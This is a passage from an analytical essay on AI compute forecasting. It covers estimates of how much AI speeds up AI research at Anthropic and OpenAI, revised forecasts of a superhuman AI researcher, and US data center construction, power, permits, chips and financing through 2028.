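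Kwa's model sets ρ to zero but gives labor a low weight, about 0.21 using the middle of his ranges. If AI automates half the research tasks, people can put twice as much effort into the other half, which raises research output by about 16%. Automating 99% of tasks makes labor 100 times as productive but raises output only 2.6-fold.

His median forecast is still that AI will automate 99% of AI research in 2032. Both compute and automation grow quickly in the model, and compute matters more for research output. He assumes that compute keeps growing after 2029, but more slowly. The forecast is therefore a reason to expect rapid progress if growth in the supply of chips slows, but it is little evidence about what would happen if the supply stopped growing.

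Experiments probably limit progress less than this suggests. Better research taste lets developers learn more from each experiment, and more efficient algorithms reduce the compute that many experiments need. Lifland also expects developers with abundant AI labor to shift toward research that needs less compute. But some ideas work only at large scale, so testing them will still take a lot of compute however many researchers a developer has.

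OpenAI expects compute to become a tighter constraint as other bottlenecks ease, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company had added both coding agents and compute, so the record doesn't show which mattered more.

OpenAI reports that the median respondent in a survey of its researchers would give up 30% of the team's compute to keep frontier coding agents for three months. If R&D compute grows 2.7-fold a year, as OpenAI's did in 2025, the team would regain that compute in about four months. By this measure, the agents were worth a substantial amount of compute but were far from a replacement for chips. However, the trade was hypothetical, so the answers are weak evidence, and the agents are improving quickly.

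### What developers and METR measured

By Anthropic's rating, the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. A larger share of the work doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. In its public August report, Anthropic said the speed-up from AI was less than twofold. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. That version's central estimate was just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

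METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Its main evidence was Anthropic's version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's broader estimate was about 2, though it would not rule out anything from 1.3 to 3. METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

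That would be a very large effect. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 9.2 ECI points, the Llama average, then compute accounts for 6.4 of the usual 14 points a year and everything else for 7.6. For the total to double to 28 while compute grows as before, everything else would have to add 21.6 points a year, nearly three times as many as it does now.

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures, rating themselves about 12 times as productive with the newest internal model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because one person's gains don't carry over to the whole company. With Kwa's weight for labor, 12 times the labor would raise research output only about 1.7-fold. This is well short of a threefold increase, so labor may matter more than he assumed, or METR's estimate may be too high.

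The estimate depends heavily on the choice of data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and the estimate drops to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. The index favors tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The newest models in the data are also unreleased. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi concedes that results from public models could be read as a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no lasting change in speed. That reading fits the public ECI record, which stayed close to its old trend through September.

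METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore can't settle these doubts. Some acceleration from AI seems likely, since Anthropic's own estimates also suggest it, but its size is much less certain.

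OpenAI's data show why better agents might speed up research less than their number suggests. In October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them. Naam's evidence from company data gives good reason to distrust dates based on time horizons. It is weaker evidence against METR's finding at Anthropic, because agents can speed up research without completing long tasks alone. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, and said METR had concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

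### The forecasts after METR's report

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that METR's findings implied a 1.7-fold acceleration in research due to AI. Under their most aggressive forecast from August, the chance of that much acceleration by November was less than 4%. An acceleration of this size would put AI's effect on research speed five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, whereas in August they had judged it to be well behind.

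They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. When they kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold figure, the median date was February 2027. Requiring the simulations to also match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May made the median later, because that implies slower growth since then. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

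Several of these methods extend trends in Anthropic's data, and the METR report was the biggest influence on the forecasters, so the methods are not independent checks. A toy model by Davidson also points to 2027, but it assumes the loop sustains itself without more chips, which is the point in dispute. The forecasters are still working out why their model was wrong. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. That seems more reasonable than treating it as likely based on one estimate whose plausible range starts at 1.3.

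### How much compute growth AI research could replace

The earlier example of a spending freeze shows how much a lasting speed-up would help. In that example, a capability needs a thousand times today's effective compute, and spending and the length of training runs stop growing. Suppose that AI research doubles the logarithmic rate of algorithmic progress, so that algorithmic efficiency grows ninefold a year instead of threefold.

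| How algorithmic progress responds to the freeze | Wait at the old rate | Wait with AI research |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't slow | 4.6 years | 2.7 years |
| Half of it slows in proportion to compute | 6.4 years | 3.9 years |
| All of it slows in proportion to compute | about 10 years | 7.3 years |

Without a freeze, the wait is 2.5 years at the old rate, so in the top row AI research almost fully replaces the lost compute. In the bottom row, AI research saves about three years but still leaves a long delay. Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year while METR measured the acceleration, so METR's finding isn't evidence for any one of the three rows over the others.

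If compute keeps growing, the same speed-up shortens the wait from 2.5 years to 1.8. A forecaster who predicted the growth in chips correctly but kept algorithmic progress at threefold a year would then forecast too late a date. Cotra and Davidson already made this error in Bio Anchors and Takeoff Speeds.

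## How much data center capacity is being built, and when it will run

Most of the buildings that will house AI chips in 2027 are already under construction, as are many of those for 2028. A gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, so current construction shows much of the capacity that will be available over the next two years. It is a weaker guide to how many chips will be installed. Sales of AI computing power are growing 2.5-fold a year, and sustaining that rate through 2028 would cost far more than the record sums companies are spending in 2026.

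### From cleared land to a released model

Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes 2.1 years to build. Individual projects range from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Epoch AI counts from when it first sees land clearing or construction until the site reaches 1 GW, so its estimate excludes the time a developer needs to find land, permits and a power supply. Developers have begun building their own gas plants because the wait for a grid connection is so long, as Thomas reports in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* (2026).

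Cleanview, a company that tracks US data centers through permits and satellite images, reports that site work began in April 2026 at the Monarch campus in West Virginia, which Nscale is building for Anthropic. The first building went up in October. At Project Jupiter, a site in New Mexico for OpenAI, Cleanview saw no buildings going up seven months after work began.

| Step | Time | Example or basis |
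|---|---|---|
| Land clearing to foundations and steel | 6 months or more | Monarch, Project Jupiter |
| Finished roof to first working chips | 5 months | Epoch AI's standard assumption |
| Sale of a chip to its first use | 3 months | Epoch AI's assumption |
| First working chips to a full site | about 13 months | OpenAI's Stargate Abilene in Texas, if on schedule |
| Working chips to a released model | 5 to 10 months | xAI's Colossus 1, then Grok 3 and Grok 4 |

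These times don't simply add up, because developers fit out one building while they put up the next. The last row is also rough. Colossus 1 reached 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 in July. (xAI reportedly built Colossus 1 in 122 days, after hearing that it would take two years, so money and urgency can shorten the earlier steps a lot.)

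It typically takes two and a half to three years to go from clearing land for a gigawatt-scale site to releasing a model that used the whole site. The first model to use all of a site cleared in December 2026 would therefore be released in the second half of 2029, although the site's first buildings could contribute to earlier models. The wait used to be shorter. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that developers once needed to rent only small amounts of compute, then had to negotiate for tens of thousands of chips, and now need new data centers and chip factories to scale further.

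### What the construction counts include

In November 2026, Cleanview counted 65 GW of data centers operating in the US and 58 GW under construction. Developers started building 38 GW in twelve months, twice as much as in the twelve months before. They started a record 11.7 GW in the second quarter of 2026, 8.4 GW in the third and 4.6 GW in October.

The third-quarter drop happened because developers started fewer buildings (65 instead of 96), not smaller ones. Timing may explain part of the drop. Three very large buildings made up more than a third of October's total, and the third quarter would have reached 10 GW if developers had started them in September. Even without them, the quarter was the third-biggest on record, 55% above the same quarter of 2025.

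Cleanview's totals include data centers that have nothing to do with AI. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that AI chips worldwide draw tens of gigawatts, so AI probably accounts for a minority of the capacity already operating in the US. Its share of new construction is probably much higher, since the biggest new sites are for AI. Cleanview counts a building as started when its foundations and steel go up, months after Epoch AI would have counted it.

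Other counts have a different scope. MSCI's *Capital Trends* (2026) gives a little over 12 GW of US construction starts in 2025, excluding data centers that companies build for themselves. The consultancy DatacenterHawk counts only colocation, meaning space that operators rent out. InfoCom's *Ξεπέρασε το σύνολο του 2025 η ισχύς των data centers* (2026) reports DatacenterHawk's worldwide figure as 77 GW built or leased in advance by the third quarter of 2026, compared with 51 GW for 2025. Of that space, 1.8% was vacant.

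Capacity figures also aren't always comparable, because some companies report IT power, which covers chips and servers, while others report total facility power, which adds cooling and lighting. Capacity also differs from consumption. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues in The New York Times cite an estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis that data centers worldwide consumed 64 GW in 2025. Cleanview's similar figure of 65 GW is the amount that US sites alone could draw.

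### The largest sites

Between August 2024 and June 2026, the record for computing capacity at a single site doubled every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. Epoch AI fitted this trend to only ten record-setting points. When it varied their sizes and dates within plausible limits, growth was mostly between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. The record for power capacity has doubled about every ten months. More efficient chips probably explain most of the difference.

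SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, holds the current record. The other rows in the table are projections that Epoch AI made in June 2026 or has kept since.

| Site | Main user | H100-equivalents | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1.5 million | operating |
| Stargate Abilene | OpenAI | 1.0 million | November 2026 |
| Goodnight | Google | 2.0 million | October 2027 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | not listed | 3.5 million | November 2027 |
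| Hyperion | Meta | 3.7 million | January 2028 |
| Stargate UAE | OpenAI | 2.0 million | January 2028 |
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 1.7 million | March 2028 |

Epoch AI expects no site much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It then expects Cedar Rapids and Hyperion to bring the record back to the trend. However, extending the fitted line to January 2028 gives about 5.2 million H100-equivalents, and Hyperion would be roughly 30% below that. This gap is barely within the range Epoch AI considers normal.

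Epoch AI's projections for single sites have moved in both directions. In June, it expected Colossus 2 to have 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and it now estimates 1.5 million. The projection for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin fell. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, from late 2025, projected about 5 million H100-equivalents there within two years. By June 2026, Epoch AI projected about 0.9 million for February 2027 and no further expansion before the data end in April 2028. A forecast for the whole industry is safer than one for a single site, because errors like these partly cancel.

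### From gigawatts to a training run

Stargate Abilene can be used to estimate how much compute a gigawatt supports. Epoch AI estimates that the site will need 1.2 GW of power, cost $32 billion, and have a peak speed of about 2e21 8-bit operations per second. An H100 performs about 2e15 of these operations per second, so the site is equivalent to about a million H100s. A 100-day run on the whole site, in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization, would use about 3.5e27 FLOP, ten times as much as the earlier example with 100,000 H100s.

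Such a run would use about seven times as much compute as Grok 4's. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would double the compute to 7e27 FLOP, while 15% utilization would cut the 16-bit figure to 1.3e27 FLOP. If OpenAI started the run as soon as the site was full and took as long as xAI did, the model would come out between spring and autumn 2027.

It is hard to estimate how many chips a site has from its power when its hardware isn't public. Abilene has about 830,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which cost $35 billion, had about 700,000 on 1.1 gigawatts, or 640,000 per gigawatt, according to Epoch AI. A smaller site, described in Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA*, has 88,000 on 82 megawatts, or about 1.1 million per gigawatt, but that counts only IT power. Colossus 2 probably has around 1.5 million H100-equivalents in total, since the largest sites are now close to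 a gigawatt. Someone who knows only a site's power could therefore misjudge its computing capacity by a factor of two.

By the same method, a 100-day run on all of Hyperion would use 1.3e28 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic or 2.5e28 in 8-bit. If Meta started it in January 2028, it would finish in April. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4, it would reach about 4e28 FLOP by then, so even the largest planned site would fall short of the trend unless Meta trained for longer or linked several sites. Epoch AI notes that developers have linked separate campuses for training, though not yet for the largest runs.

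### Chip sales and the money behind them

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for H100s. Growth may have slowed again recently, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. Epoch AI suggests the apparent slowdown could also reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

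By contrast, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. For comparison, all the AI chips sold through the end of 2025 add up to about 20 million.

Total capacity reacts slowly to changes in chip sales. With sales growing 2.5-fold a year, the latest year's chips make up about 60% of all those ever sold. If sales then stayed flat, total capacity would still grow by a factor of 1.6 in the next year and 1.4 in the year after, instead of 2.5 (ignoring chips that companies retire).

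Satariano and colleagues report an Epoch AI projection of about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2028, ten times their figure for mid-2026. The projection assumes that capacity keeps doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year. The computing power a dollar buys is growing 1.49-fold a year, so spending on chips must rise about 1.7-fold a year for the computing power sold to grow 2.5-fold.

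Goldman Sachs projects that Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle will spend about $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, up from roughly $400 billion in 2025. If the 2026 total grew at the same rate as the required spending on chips, it would reach about $1.3 trillion in 2027 and $2.1 trillion in 2028.

The research firm IDC has a lower forecast, in which global investment in AI infrastructure passes $1 trillion by 2029, up from $318 billion in 2025. IDC evidently counts fewer kinds of spending, since its 2025 figure for the whole world is below Goldman Sachs's for five companies. But if investment reaches $1 trillion only in 2029, it will have grown by about a third a year. At current price trends, that would let chip sales double each year instead of growing 2.5-fold.

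Peter DeSantis, who leads Amazon's work on foundational AI models, told The New York Times that the company had doubled its computing capacity since 2022 and would double it again by 2027.

Spending on data center buildings is easier to follow because the US Census Bureau publishes it every month. In September 2026 it was at an annual rate of $96 billion, 90% more than a year earlier (Richter, *No Inflection Point Yet*, 2026). This figure excludes servers and networking equipment, which cost far more than the buildings.

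### What can run by the end of 2028

A project's announced capacity can be far larger than its operating capacity, as with Stargate, the joint project of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. The companies announced $500 billion of investment. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) projected that the project would have more than 9 GW of capacity in the US by 2029. It reported that only 0.6 GW was in operation, all of it in Abilene, and that construction was active at six other sites.

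| Stage | Public figure | When it could run |
|---|---|---|
| Operating | 65 GW in the US | now |
| Under construction | 58 GW in the US | mostly by mid-2028 |
| Leased | 18 GW worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 | depends on the state of the building |
| Planned | about 385 GW in the US | mostly after 2028 |

Thomas's figure of 158.6 GW for 41% of the US pipeline implies a planned total of about 387 GW. At the recent pace of 38 GW a year, developers would need about ten years just to start building all of it. Some plans are also less advanced than they sound. The website of one developer, Fermi America, said the first stage of construction was complete when Cleanview could see no buildings going up in satellite images. Plans on this scale show that developers want to keep growing, but they are of very little use for predicting capacity in 2027 or 2028.

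Financing is harder to observe, but a signed lease is a useful sign of it because a tenant has committed to pay for the space. The record 18 GW in the table is DatacenterHawk's figure, as reported in TechRadar's *AI data centers are taking over new capacity*. A lease doesn't show when the capacity will run, however. Oracle has agreed to an 18-year lease at Project Jupiter, but Epoch AI doesn't expect the site to reach its full 2.2 GW until late 2028.

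Buildings can also go up before anyone has paid for the chips. Cleanview estimates that the data centers started in 2026 will cost about $1 trillion to build and equip, more than Goldman Sachs expects the five companies to spend that year. Since the chips go in last, much of that money will be spent in 2027 and 2028. Counting buildings under construction is therefore a good way to estimate future data center space, but a less reliable way to estimate future compute.

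The count gives fairly firm dates for when building space will be ready. If land clearing takes about six months of Epoch AI's 2.1 years, a building needs roughly 19 months from its first steel to full operation. At least 20 of the 58 GW were already under way by late 2025, so they should be running by about mid-2027. The rest should follow by mid-2028, barring delays and cancellations. A building has to start by about May 2027 to be running by the end of 2028, so capacity in the second half of 2028 depends on decisions that developers and state governments have yet to make.

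The projection of 200 million H100-equivalents also depends on those decisions. It would add about 180 million to those already installed. The 58 GW under construction in the US would hold 87 million if all of it went to AI, at Colossus 2's density of around 1.5 million per gigawatt. Sites in other countries, more efficient chips and new hardware in old buildings could supply much of the difference, but supplying all of it would probably also require buildings that nobody has started yet. The leading developers won't get all of this capacity. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025.

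## What could delay or cancel the data centers

Many data centers open late, but developers rarely abandon one they have started to build. Goldman Sachs raised its forecast of new US capacity during 2026, despite many headlines about cancellations that year. Most of the obstacles, including the state pauses that followed the November elections, affect projects that aren't yet under construction, so they threaten capacity in 2029 and later more than in 2027. A shortage of chips or money could reduce capacity sooner.

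### The claim that half of planned capacity won't arrive

Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) expects about 60% of the US capacity scheduled for the next year to open on time, and about 50% over the next two years. The schedules come from Aterio, which tracks individual sites through permits, announcements and satellite images. In the past, 72% of data centers due within a year opened on time, so the bank expects more delays than usual. The Week's *Data centers* summarized the forecast as a warning that only half of planned capacity may come to fruition in the near term, which could suggest that the other half might never open.

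Goldman Sachs's forecast of new US capacity, 13.6 GW in 2026 and 36.3 GW in 2027, already allows for delays. The bank calls these additions "scheduled", but the 2026 figure matches the 2.2 GW that opened in the first quarter plus the 11.5 GW it expected for the rest of the year after adjusting for delays. Halving the 2027 figure to account for delays would therefore probably count them twice. Even after allowing for delays, the 2027 forecast is more than four times the 8.5 GW that developers added in 2025.

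The other estimate, from Sightline Climate (2026), is that 30% to 50% of the 16 GW of capacity planned worldwide for 2026 was unlikely to open that year. Only 5 GW was under construction. Sightline tracks sites above 50 MW that developers have announced since 2024, so its sample leans toward new and ambitious projects. According to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), Sightline had recorded only nine cancellations and still expected a record year. Bloomberg then reported a US version of the estimate, with 5 GW of about 12 GW under construction. TechRadar repeated it in *If one piece of your supply chain is delayed*, under a headline saying that nearly half of US data centers were being canceled or delayed.

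In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, SemiAnalysis (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) disputes this second estimate, not Goldman Sachs's. It argues that the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction, and that the missing projects were speculative announcements that nobody should have expected in 2026. Over six months, SemiAnalysis had changed its forecast for the end of 2026 by about 1% for sites that North American hyperscalers build for themselves and by less than 5% for colocation.

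SemiAnalysis sells this forecast to investors and technology companies, and the article is partly an advertisement for it, but later figures support the article's main point. US capacity grew by nearly 30% between January and late November, according to The Business Times' *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power and gas demand*. Goldman Sachs's figures imply a capacity of about 45 GW at the end of 2025, so the growth was roughly 13 GW. That is already more than the 12 GW of which half was supposedly lost, though this is only a rough check because the two counts cover different sites. Goldman now expects 18 GW of growth for the whole year, a third more than it did in May, according to HeadTopics' *Goldman Sachs Forecasts 52 Gigawatts of US Data Center Power by 2028* (2026).

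These estimates measure different things. Goldman Sachs compares openings with published schedules, Sightline checks recent announcements for signs of construction, and SemiAnalysis reports how much its own forecast has changed. A site that opens a year later than its developer promised can still be on time in SemiAnalysis's forecast. None of the three found that developers had canceled half of their planned capacity.

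Large AI sites do get delayed, though. Tom's Hardware (2026) describes a 1.4 GW campus that Oracle is building for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, and that was due in the second half of 2026. In April, satellite images showed six cleared plots, with signs of building on only one. The satellite-analysis company SynMax thought 2027 was more realistic, but the companies involved denied any delay. More broadly, Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) forecasts that slow construction will push nearly a third of the US capacity it expects for 2027 and 2028 past its planned year. So the earlier estimate that most of the 58 GW now under construction will be running by mid-2028 is probably somewhat optimistic.

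### Power

Before connecting a large data center, a utility studies whether its lines and power plants can carry the load, then builds whatever is missing. In several metropolitan areas this now takes seven to ten years, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. Equipment adds to the wait. Suppliers quote three to five years for one small part that every large transformer needs, and GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have sold out their main product lines three to four years ahead. A US plant that Hitachi Energy announced in September 2025 won't operate until 2028. A developer that wants large electrical equipment for 2028 must therefore already have ordered most of it. Rich companies pay in advance to keep their place in the queue, so shortages hit smaller developers hardest.

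Many developers now plan to generate their own power. Gas-fired capacity in development for US data centers nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, to 189 GW, according to UA.News' *Goldman Sachs expects 52 GW of US data centers in 2028*. That is more than three times the data center capacity under construction, so much of it is presumably speculative, like the data centers it would serve.

On-site generation avoids the grid queue but can cause other delays, as it has at Project Jupiter, the New Mexico site for OpenAI. The developers applied to build two gas plants, each with projected emissions just under the limit that triggers a stricter review. State regulators doubted that the plants could stay under it. In April 2026 Oracle switched to fuel cells, which pollute less but still need gas, and the pipeline to supply it did not have permission to cross state land. In May the federal energy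 regulator opened a full review of the route. Knuhtsen and colleagues moved the forecast date for the site's first power from 2027 to 2029, although in June Oracle still promised delivery in the first half of 2027. If they are right, Epoch AI's estimate that the site will reach its full 2.2 GW in late 2028 is too early.

The most immediate power problem is in Texas. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers waiting to join the state's grid, and the grid operator, ERCOT, paused approvals to switch on data centers of 75 MW or more. As of November 28, there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted the pause, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. ERCOT must give state regulators two reports by December 10, and the regulators plan to discuss them a week later. Unlike a halt to building permits, which only affects projects that have yet to start, this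 pause can keep a finished data center from switching on. If it lasted well into 2027, it could delay capacity that is treated as nearly certain in counts of data centers under construction.

The Texas queue itself is weak evidence of lost capacity, because it holds requests for more than 474 GW on a grid whose demand has never gone much above 90 GW. In September, ERCOT provisionally put 66.4 GW in its top tier and excluded 302.2 GW from its first round of studies.

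Generating capacity may become the tighter limit later. Goldman Sachs expects data centers' share of US peak summer demand to double from 4.1% in 2025 to 8.5% in 2027. It thinks the Mid-Atlantic, Mid-Continent and Northwest regions, which plan relatively little new capacity, may eventually have to turn some data centers away.

### Permits and state pauses

After the November elections, nine states have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause on new data centers. These states have 41% of planned US capacity. More than four fifths of that is in Texas (88.4 GW), Ohio (21.9 GW) and Georgia (20.2 GW), according to Thomas. Most of the candidates promised to stop new projects only until their states had written new rules.

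The new governors differ in how much they can do. Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, wants a moratorium until data centers meet conditions on union labor, utility costs and energy supply, but Republicans control both chambers of the legislature. In Georgia, Democrats also won a majority on the commission that sets the terms on which the main utility supplies data centers. New York's one-year moratorium dates from July (Long and Webb, 2026, *'I wouldn't call it panic'*). The opposition is bipartisan. Morning Energy's *Election Aftershocks* (2026) reports that limits on data centers won 44 of 45 local votes, with median support of about 77% in both Trump-voting and Harris-voting counties.

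Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, written for SemiAnalysis, call a long permit freeze in Texas the biggest single risk to the US buildout. In June, SemiAnalysis had dismissed moratoriums because they covered places where hardly anyone was building. Maine, for instance, came close to a statewide ban but had less than 5 MW planned. That argument no longer works after the elections. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen still consider 2027 largely safe, because about three quarters of the 33.8 GW due in their 20 leading states is already under construction, but most of the 62.2 GW they expect in 2028 is not.

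Texas stopped issuing environmental permits to data centers in September and resumed in mid-November. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a new pause from January 19. Rystad Energy estimates what it would cost:

| Texas scenario | Capacity delayed |
|---|---|
| New pause until rules take effect in September 2027 | about 3 GW |
| The same, but agencies take six to eight months to clear the backlog | about 7 GW |
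| Pauses continue for another year | over 10 GW |

Even in the last case, the US would have about 170 GW of installed capacity at the end of 2029 instead of 177 GW, and Rystad Energy expects most of the delayed sites to open by the end of 2030. The effect is small partly because only 16% of the planned capacity that Rystad Energy expects to open still needs approval. It also never expected most of the exposed projects to open on schedule. Developers have announced 300 GW for 2027 to 2030, and Rystad Energy expects 121 GW to open in those years. Its figures imply that about two thirds of the capacity announced for 2027 and 2028 will open in those two years, but only a quarter of the capacity announced for 2029 and 2030 will open in that period.

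A pause from January to September would cover the last few months in which developers can start building a data center and have it running by the end of 2028. Most Texas projects without permits by January would miss that date, though some developers may apply early to avoid this.

Disagreements about ordinary construction matter more. Adding up their yearly figures, SemiAnalysis expects at least 96 GW of new US capacity in 2027 and 2028 together, Goldman Sachs about 88 GW and Rystad Energy about 72 GW. The gap between the highest and lowest is more than twice the delay from the longest Texas pause. (None of these totals is limited to AI.)

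The elections may have a more lasting effect on the price of grid capacity. From January, Virginia will require data centers to sign 14-year contracts and post collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, or $1.5 billion for a gigawatt. Such rules mostly deter speculative projects and will mainly affect data centers opening after 2028. ABI Research's *2026 U.S. Midterm Elections to Slow New Data Center Construction* (2026) is more pessimistic than Rystad Energy's forecast and predicts that construction starts will slow sharply from 2027, but it also predicts that sites already under construction will go ahead, as Rystad does.

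### Chips

An AI chip combines processors from the most advanced factories, mostly those of the Taiwanese company TSMC, with stacks of fast memory that supply the processors with data. Joining them is a separate step called advanced packaging. A shortage of any of the three limits how many chips Nvidia or Google can sell, and new factories take years to build. SK Hynix, a leading maker of this memory, forecasts a shortage through 2030.

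Chipmakers met the first surge in demand partly by switching factories from graphics chips to AI chips. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that the industry was already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year before ChatGPT and could switch fairly easily. Because chipmakers can't repeat that switch indefinitely, further growth depends more on new factories, and a memory plant approved in 2027 would add little to the supply of chips before 2029.

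A shortage like this raises the price of chips and limits how many go into data centers, but it doesn't lead to canceled buildings. If expensive memory kept the amount of compute a dollar buys from growing, spending would have to grow 2.5-fold a year, instead of 1.7-fold, to keep chip sales on their recent path.

Large buyers are trying to secure supply years ahead. According to a reader's comment under Cleanview's newsletter, Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion between August and October 2026, mostly for memory over several years. If the figures are right, Nvidia isn't preparing for a slump. But such contracts mostly determine who gets the memory, and they increase the total supply only if they lead suppliers to build more factories.

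### Labor and first-time developers

The United States is short of roughly 439,000 skilled construction workers, according to an Allianz Research figure cited in ProLift's *Tech companies need more data centers*. ProLift moves heavy equipment and has a commercial interest in the subject, but Goldman Sachs also names shortages of labor and supplies as the most common causes of delay. Developers respond with higher wages, on-site housing and factory-made sections that need fewer workers to assemble.

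Developers' inexperience makes these problems worse. First-time developers account for almost half of the US pipeline, according to Bloomberg's Chris Bryant, quoted in The Week. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe one such project in New Jersey. DataOne, which had never built a US data center, promised the cloud company Nebius a first 50 MW in four months. The walls went up quickly, but suppliers delivered late and the cooling equipment took much longer to install. DataOne had promised 100 MW by the end of 2025 but had only about 25 MW running in mid-December. The first 50 MW took ten or eleven months, which is still fast by industry standards.

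Delays of this kind last months rather than years, and mainly shift capacity from 2027 into 2028 and from 2028 into 2029. Careful forecasters already allow for many of them.

### Money

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta can pay for many of their data centers with profits from their older businesses. Oracle, smaller cloud companies and new developers depend more on borrowing, and their lenders rely on tenants' promises to pay. Many of those tenants are AI companies such as OpenAI, which reportedly plans to turn a profit in 2030. If one of these companies ran short of money, its landlords would have trouble repaying their lenders.

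People who expect a bust argue that AI companies can't earn enough to pay for all this equipment, which ages quickly. A rough calculation shows how much revenue they would need. Goldman Sachs assumes $80,500 for each of Nvidia's new Rubin chips, including its share of the server. At the bank's figures for power use and construction, the building and power supply add about $63,000 per chip. If the chips and servers last five years and everything else lasts 20, annual depreciation is about $13 for every $100 spent. If companies spend what the 2.5-fold growth in chip sales requires, they will spend about $4.1 trillion from 2026 to 2028, and annual depreciation will reach about $550 billion.

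In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of a little over $100 billion. That revenue would have to double every year until the end of 2028 to match that cost, which excludes staff, electricity and interest. Other companies also earn money from these chips, so the two don't have to cover the whole cost themselves. But if revenue fell well short, lenders would lend less and chip orders would fall. The glut of chips would also lower rents on those already installed, causing more loans to go bad.

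However, revenue has grown much faster than this. The combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $30.4 billion at the end of 2025 and more than tripled in about eight months. Computing power is also scarce. Google agreed in June to pay SpaceX around $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia chips, according to The Tribune's *AI infrastructure struggling to keep pace with surging demand* (2026). That is about $100,000 per chip per year. Even at Goldman Sachs's figure for the full cost of a newer chip, SpaceX would recover its investment in about 17 months, ignoring running costs.

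When one customer drops out, another often takes the space. Oracle and OpenAI abandoned plans to expand the Stargate site in Abilene, but in October the site's developer started construction there on a 450 MW building for Microsoft. Anthropic has taken over Colossus 1, which xAI couldn't fully use.

The reply is convincing for 2026 but weaker for 2028, because rents are usually high just before new supply arrives. In Goldman Sachs's downside scenario, the share of data center space in use falls to around 80% by 2030, while in its optimistic one demand exceeds supply until then. A bust before 2029 would probably happen only if revenue growth slowed abruptly within the next year or two, and there was no sign of that in late 2026.

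If buyers did run short of money, the effect on compute would be quick, because they could save most of a site's cost by leaving the nearly finished building without chips. Morning Energy estimates that each year a data center sits idle waiting for power costs $8.4 million to $14.7 million per megawatt if its chips have been delivered, compared with less than $1 million if construction hasn't started. Long delays in connecting power could therefore cause financial trouble even while demand for computing stays strong.

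### Which constraints could act before 2029

The ranking below depends on how soon each constraint could reduce the number of working chips, and by how much.

| Constraint | Before 2029 | After 2028 |
|---|---|---|
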